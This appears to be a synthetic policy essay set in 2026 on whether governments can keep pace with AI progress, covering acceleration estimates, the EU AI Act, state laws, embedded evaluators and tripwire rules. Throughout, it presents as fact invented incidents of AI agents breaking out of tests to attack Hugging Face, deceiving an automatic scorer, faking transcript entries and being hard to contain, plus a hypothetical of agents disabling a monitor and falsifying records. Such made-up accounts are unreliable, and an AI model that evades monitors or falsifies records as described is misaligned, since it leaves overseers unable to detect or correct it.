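Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models intensively. These three measures may therefore share a bias, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

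The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

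Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on "around twice" but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

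METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A company would get the same speed-up if AI did two-fifths of its research instantly. This fits METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

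A small experiment provides similar evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants either an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what the others had in eight. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking researchers how much AI helps them, but the experiment covered only one task, and its result could be measured by timing the program.

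If more computing power does not explain the acceleration, better methods probably do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, which means efficiency doubles roughly every 4.6 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such improvements have been the main source of recent gains in ability. Governments will find this progress hard to track, because satellite images let them count data centres but do not reveal better training methods.

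Outsiders cannot check METR's central finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of the company's algorithmic progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment. Its estimate is probably the best available, but it covers only one company's results on well-specified tasks.

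### The EU AI Act and the American bills

The EU's AI Act is a natural case for measuring the speed of government, because it is the most ambitious law of its kind and every stage has a date. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 as a product safety law. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. It had few provisions suited to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

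ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on the developers of general-purpose models. That November France, Germany and Italy, which hoped to develop AI companies of their own, opposed binding rules for such models and nearly caused the talks to fail. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 40 months after the proposal.

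Most of the EU AI Act's rules did not apply immediately. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. A code of practice explaining how developers can comply was due in May 2025 but arrived in July. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

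The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, should have applied from the same day, but the EU delayed them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The committees writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, and companies objected to following the rules without those standards. Rapid AI progress had little to do with the delay.

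The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, reported more than 125 staff in 2025. Far fewer than that can examine a frontier model, because the staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe. But METR's work at Anthropic took less than 30 person-weeks. A small team can learn a great deal if a company gives it access, so headcount may matter less than access and the ability to hire a few people with the right skills.

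The new powers took effect 20 days too late for the summer's most serious incident, in which Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

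Some lawyers think the Commission will find that it has no case. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. If the lawyers are right, the EU spent five years on a law that does not cover the incidents its officials most want to investigate. But the exemption was meant to protect research, and a faster parliament could have written the same one.

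The frontier AI bills of 2026 stalled in Congress, and the states moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect 12 months after it was introduced in January 2025, or about 23 months after the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after legislators introduced it. Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026, but its audits do not start until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state laws were quicker than the EU's partly because they are much narrower.

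### Putting the two speeds together

If a law takes *T* months to put in place and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in that time. The table shows this factor for several laws, using both the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and the four-month doubling time that fits more recent models.

| Government action | Time taken | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 4 months |
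|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008, from Lehman's collapse to signature | 18 days | 1.06-fold | 1.1-fold |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to force | 12 months | 3-fold | 8-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 40 months | 50-fold | 1,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 months | 500-fold | 55,000-fold |

The 50-fold figure applies to the drafting of the AI Act, because the slower trend describes those years better. If the faster trend continued, growth would be 1,000-fold during the drafting of another law that took as long, and legislators would have to finish in about 23 months to keep it to 50-fold.

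A 1,000-fold longer horizon does not mean 1,000 times the danger. An agent that can complete two-month tasks instead of two-day ones may be able to do something entirely new, or just more of the same. The ratio also does not measure how many people use AI, how well they are protected, or whether a law depends on the details of the technology. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, works just as well for a model with a horizon 1,000 times longer. The largest figures in the table are not forecasts, since no one has tasks 55,000 times longer to test a model on.

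The comparison also overstates the delay for governments that already have a law in place. Once an agency has the power to act, *T* is the time it takes to use that power, not the time parliament took to grant it. If a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack opens in December, it will start about five months after the incident. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 2.4-fold in that period. That is much more manageable, which is a good reason to grant broad powers early and fill in the details later.

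### How speed can weaken government

Faster progress could make governing harder in several ways, which people often fail to distinguish. The table gives an example of each at both doubling times.

| Mechanism | Example | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter warning | Time for the horizon to grow eightfold, from worrying to dangerous | 21 months | 12 months |
| Stale evidence | Growth since a study that is a year old | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
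| Fewer chances to learn | Doublings between two revisions of a rule, three years apart | 5 | 9 |
| Wider knowledge gap | Lead of a model that a company has used internally for four months | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Stronger pressure to race | Growth a company misses by pausing for three months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

Faster AI progress gives governments less warning. A ministry that needs 15 months to train inspectors has enough time in the slower case but not in the faster one. Recent forecasts show how abruptly the expected warning can shrink. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave even odds that before 2029 AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters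 involved expected this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They may well be wrong, since they relied on a speed-up that METR itself could not estimate precisely. But a ministry that had planned around the August forecast would have lost more than a year of expected preparation time in three months.

**Stale evidence** is the best-supported of the mechanisms. METR's tasks became too easy for the best models soon after METR had doubled the number of long ones. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is also going out of date. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain, an ability that needed 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force would now need about one sixty-fifth as many, so a model with that ability could fall far below the threshold. If someone keeps track of these changes, the Commission can correct the problem by changing the threshold without a new law or by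 designating smaller models individually.

**Faster progress leaves fewer chances to learn from mistakes at each step in ability.** A safeguard that stops this year's agents may fail against much better ones before anyone has seen how it performs. The evidence that there are fewer chances overall is thin, and some of it points the other way. Faster progress can produce more accidents in a year, and so more to learn from. Several developers had testing incidents in 2026, and METR's investigators needed only six days at OpenAI to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

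Anthropic's August risk report is a clear example of a wider knowledge gap between companies and the state. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible.

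METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, nearly enough time for one doubling at the recent pace. The speed of AI progress is only one cause of this delay. Companies in slow-moving industries also keep secrets, and a legal right to the private report would have removed most of the delay however fast the models were improving.

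Fast progress strengthens the pressure to race. A company that pauses for three months to run safety tests falls further behind when its competitors are moving quickly. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This shows that competition affects what the public gets to know, but not that companies cut their safety work when progress speeds up. Competition may also be causing the fast progress, rather than the reverse. A record of how long each company tested each model before using it would help to settle this.

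### Reasons to think governments can keep up

The most serious challenge to all this is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the slow process of firms and people changing their habits to suit it. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until owners rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors in place of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, at the pace people and firms can adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

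On this view, the time horizon measures the wrong thing. A model that can do a month's work in a laboratory has little effect on a hospital that is still deciding whether to let it draft letters, and the hospital's regulator has years to prepare. Naam's figures support this view, as does METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the finding did not surprise him.

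Slow adoption probably gives governments more time to deal with gradual disempowerment and failures of shared components than the doubling times imply, since both need AI to become deeply embedded in ordinary institutions. But other routes to severe harm don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's own tests. Criminals aren't slowed by procurement rules or worried patients, and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks suggests that they adopt new tools quickly. A company can also use its models to speed up its own research before anyone else adopts them.

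Governments can also move much faster than the EU did. Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. By 3 October the US president had signed a law that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion, even though the House had rejected the first version. In March 2020 the British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. The American CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, became law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

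This speed depended on earlier work. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue plan, called "Break the Glass", in April 2008, five months before they needed it. They mainly lacked money, which a legislature can supply with a vote, but a vote can't create a team that knows how to find and shut down thousands of copies of a model. The financial reforms meant to prevent another crisis took much longer. The Dodd-Frank Act came 22 months after Lehman collapsed, and regulators were still writing its rules years afterwards.

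Acting quickly can also lead to mistakes. Prosecutors who reviewed the early charges brought under the Coronavirus Act found that police had used it wrongly in every case. Even a response within weeks can be too slow. In March 2020 infections in Britain were doubling roughly every three days, so a two-week delay let them grow about 25-fold. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that can copy themselves and to malicious software that spreads between computers. To respond in time to a harm that doubles in days, a government must have powers, staff and a plan in place before the harm begins.

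A newer argument is that officials can use AI themselves, so that government speeds up along with the technology. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the results closely matched those of officials who did the same job. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 British civil servants, participants thought it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and found no good evidence that such savings made staff more productive.

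Even large savings of this kind would shorten lawmaking only a little. Suppose that drafting and analysis take up eight of a law's 40 months, and AI makes them ten times faster. The law would still take almost 33 months, because ministers must bargain, companies and citizens must have time to object, and parliaments must vote. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 300-fold in that period, instead of 1,000-fold over the full 40 months. Legislators could shorten the rest of the process too, but much of it exists so that people affected by a law can have a say in it.

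AI should help much more with supervision, where the bottleneck is often reading. An agency with a few dozen specialists cannot read a million transcripts of agents at work, but a model can at least pick out the ones worth a person's time. METR already used AI for much of its data analysis at Anthropic. Anthropic gave it free access, which was convenient for a research group but would be a weakness in a regulator. A state that depends on a company's model to inspect that company could lose its tools in a dispute, and it would have to trust the model's output to be accurate about its maker's failures. Using models from several developers, and running some on the government's own computers, would reduce both problems. People will still have to design the inspections, given that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

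## Seeing what is happening inside AI companies

Most of the information governments need to respond to dangers from frontier AI is inside a handful of companies, and no single channel provides all of it. Officials need to know what the best models can do, including models that nobody outside the company has used. They need to know where the models run inside the company, which systems the models can reach, and who would notice if the models misbehaved. They also need to hear quickly when something has gone wrong.

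| Channel | Who sees what | When | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Government or outside testers see the finished model | Shortly before release | Earlier versions, unreleased models and the company's own monitoring |
| Disclosure of internal deployment | A state office sees a summary of the company's risk assessment | About every three months | The evidence behind the summary |
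| Incident reports | A state office sees a short description | Days after the company discovers the incident | Incidents the company missed or decided did not qualify |
| Audits | An independent auditor sees the records it asks for | Usually once a year | Whatever happens between audits |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts see much of what staff see | While they are in the company | Evidence the company removes from their published findings |
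| Whistleblowers | Officials see whatever an employee chooses to tell them | At any time, or never | Anything employees don't know or are afraid to report |

Governments have relied heavily on tests before release, and in the United States the official effort is small. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the federal testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its testing is secret, and companies can decline to take part. The comparison with drugs is a little unfair, because the FDA oversees thousands of products and there are few frontier developers. But METR, a non-profit with no official powers, raised funding commitments of about $71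 million in six months, about seven times the centre's yearly budget.

More money would not fix the timing of external tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model miss the period when a misaligned model could start unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The Hugging Face attack happened during that period. Testers also cannot learn from the model alone whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the summer's incidents support the conclusion.

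### What California, New York and Illinois require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they need not publish one for a model they never release. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send these summaries every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set themselves. The summaries are confidential, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know.

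SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives them 72 hours. PolicyRisk notes that the 72 hours begin when a company determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report until it has finished investigating. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

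SB 53 counts four kinds of event as incidents, and three of them require that somebody has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York uses the same wording, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

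Under these definitions, the most important incidents of 2026 might not have qualified. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, and the company found no concealment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive an automatic scorer, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether that counted as deceiving the developer and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that would rather not file a report could answer no to both in good faith.

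The size threshold creates another gap. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer. If the laws count operations as Kaplan does, a company has no duty to report incidents involving those models, though California encourages it to. Legislators could close this gap by defining frontier models according to their capabilities.

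Suppose in March 2028 a company discovers that AI agents working on its own research have disabled a monitor and falsified their records. The company accepts that this is a critical safety incident, and nobody is in immediate danger. In the table, day 0 is the day of discovery.

| Route | When information should arrive | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | By day 3 | Department of Financial Services |
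| California incident report | By day 15 | Office of Emergency Services |
| California summary on internal use | Around day 90, if a risk assessment mentions the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| Illinois audit | Up to a year later, plus the time needed to write it up | The auditor first |
| Embedded evaluator | Possibly day 0 | The evaluator first, and the state perhaps only on publication |
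| Whistleblower | Any day, or never | Whichever authority the employee contacts |
| Test before release | Never, if the company doesn't plan to release the model | Nobody |

If the agents threatened lives, both states would require the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Otherwise, other governments might have to wait to learn about the incident. California may pass an incident report to its legislature, its governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but it does not have to. Publication can also be slow. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack appeared 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, which was quick for an investigation but far too slow for an emergency warning.

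The table also depends on the company discovering the incident promptly. The oldest of the four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search. Staff found the records only in August, while gathering material for METR, so even a 72-hour rule would have left the state uninformed for about seven months. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, but a duty to search records regularly could get reports to the state months sooner.

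### Embedded evaluators

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. They are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. The precedent is bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners at the largest American banks to read internal records and question staff throughout the year. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, because the law gives them access.

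Bank supervision is an imperfect precedent. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in those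 categories.

These terms improve on an older agreement, which covered a review that METR published five days after the announcement. Anthropic could have blocked that review's publication, although it did not. Anthropic still controls a great deal under the new terms, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

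OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. METR will study misbehaviour in one very large training run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could covertly work against their developer and to check whether the safeguards would detect it.

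Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is a useful protection. But a four-month project with an agreed scope is closer to a consultant's visit than to a bank examiner's permanent post. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

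### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The October review shows how much outside experts can establish from a company's own account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, according to the report. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models' limited abilities.

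Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, accepted as their best guess that the risk was low in July, mainly because of those limits. Safeguards and training against misalignment reassured them much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

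Correctly finding that risk is low doesn't show that a method would catch high risk. For a government planning for next year's more capable models, that uncertainty matters more than the reassurance about July.

Direct tests of the monitoring give some support to the same doubt. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research ran the attack. Companies can repair the weaknesses these exercises uncover, which is a strong argument for repeating them, but if one person can find several in three weeks, there are probably more.

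### What outsiders can still miss

The most capable models are often the ones outsiders know least about. In July, Anthropic's best model, called Model 2 in the risk report, was used only internally. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which had been released. The gap has apparently widened since then. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did so, no release would trigger the public report that California requires, and the EU's research exemption might also apply.

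Outsiders can examine internal models if companies agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The exercise was voluntary and covered one month.

Even with access, evaluators may see misleading behaviour. The risk report acknowledges, as a limitation, that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reading records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face put fake entries in their transcripts, so the records need protection from tampering.

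When evidence is redacted, readers cannot check the conclusions drawn from it, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers at least know when they are relying on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can because the science is too immature for simple verdicts. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Published evidence would also let other scientists judge the quality of the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

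*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because METR's staff are too friendly with people at AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

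METR's publications partly answer the charge that it is too friendly to AI companies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published that conclusion. But the objection about authority stands, because a company might one day want to remove an evaluator for being candid.

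Only a law can make inspectors independent of the AI companies they inspect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's own chief executive, asks for legislation on audits and embedded evaluators. Kornbluh describes a bill in Congress under which the government would assign testers to check models before release or broad internal use. A plan commissioned by California's governor would have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest companies. Both proposals would take the choice of inspector away from the company, which would do more for independence than any rule about friendships between inspectors and company staff.

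### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and officials also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

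Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak secrets, and safety researchers handle secrets that could do real harm if leaked. But the dispute may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

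SB 53 would give outside evaluators limited help. It protects certain employees who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company about a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A legislature could extend it to reports made to accredited evaluators and require companies to state in writing what their staff may tell evaluators.

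### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that full disclosure would help criminals and competitors, and Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. A description of how agents evaded a monitor could help others do the same, and details of training methods could speed up rival developers. These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator that can protect it. SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions and to keep the full versions for five years, so a regulator with the right to request those versions could obtain them.

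Giving more people access also creates more ways for information to leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Keeping sensitive material on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, can limit the risk. The companies' systems are also vulnerable. Kornbluh cites a security firm that says its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours.

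Embedded evaluators would cost little by the industry's standards. If five frontier developers each had six evaluators, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, the total would be $15 million a year, though that is more than the federal testing centre's entire budget. Taxpayers would not have to pay all of it. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

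Qualified evaluators will be harder to find than funding. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that evaluators need expertise in the specific systems they assess, and that results are hard to compare when each group uses its own methods. An evaluator who tests only the model can also miss what the model could do with better surrounding software. A government that wants to compare findings across companies will therefore have to set common methods, and it needs enough experts of its own to tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one.

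## Fixing in advance what will trigger action

Even with good inspectors, a government can lose months arguing over whether their findings are serious enough to act on. An if-then commitment settles that argument beforehand. A company promises, or a regulator requires, that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to METR, Paul Christiano, the British government and Holden Karnofsky, among others.

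*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold, or tripwire, once its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

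The commitment contains no date, so people can accept it even if they disagree about when the ability will arrive. This is a considerable advantage for AI, where forecasts vary widely. Someone who expects the ability next year expects to need the safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in thirty years, or never, expects to pay for little more than regular tests. Forecasts still matter because safeguards take time to build and a developer has to guess when to start. If it starts too late but keeps its promise, it will delay the product rather than release an unsafe one.

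### A commitment written out in full

By September 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks identify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards. They varied in how much else they settled in advance. Google's, for example, left the company to choose safeguards case by case.

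A complete rule also needs a test, a safety margin, someone to decide and a deadline. The table gives an invented rule for loss of control.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Agents could keep running on outside computers for seven days while security staff try to remove them |
| Test | Every two months, a national AI agency lets the agents try 50 times in a sealed copy of a real network |
| Safety margin | The rule applies once agents last two and a half days |
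| Action | The company installs stronger isolation and monitoring, and may not release the model or use it for AI research until these work |
| Responsible body | The agency's director confirms the result, and the action falls due anyway if the director does nothing for 14 days |
| Deadline | Three months, after which the company must stop training stronger models |
| Way out | The restrictions end once two outside teams have tried and failed to defeat the new safeguards |

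The safety margin depends on how long it takes to detect that a model has crossed the threshold and to respond. A model might cross it just after a test and go unnoticed for two months, until the next one. Analysing and confirming the result might take another month, and building the safeguards three more. If the time that agents can hold out doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) over those six months, so the rule has to apply at 7 ÷ 2.8 = 2.5 days. If the safeguards took a year to build, it would have to apply at about 12 hours. Slow responders therefore need earlier triggers, and will restrict more models that would never have become dangerous.

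Tests give weaker assurance than they appear to. If agents fail all 50 attempts, their true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company that ran 1,000 such agents might see nearly 60 succeed. Karnofsky adds that a model may do badly because the testers used it clumsily, or do well because it memorised similar tasks during training.

The ideal test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is impossible, since it would require novices to make a real one. Testers can instead give novices harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, with and without a model's help, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were quick sets of questions, much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect. Once models pass, developers learn little from the easy test and need the expensive laboratory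 one, at a time when they are in a hurry.

### What a trigger can measure

Capability tests are the most direct trigger, but lawmakers and companies have also considered three others.

| Measure | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better methods need less of it |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | It misses what a model learns later |
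| Capability tests | During or after training | Models may hide abilities or outgrow the test |
| Estimated risk | After a full analysis | Experts disagree about the estimate |

**Training compute** is easy to count, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, so California, New York and the EU all use it to decide which models their laws cover. This works only while ability and compute rise together. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the models that fall below a fixed threshold will be more capable each year.

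The two state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The developer would still need enormous computing power, but would use much of it for experiments and for producing training data.

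Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another user points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenfold cut. At a sixfold yearly gain, that would offset only about 15 months of progress.

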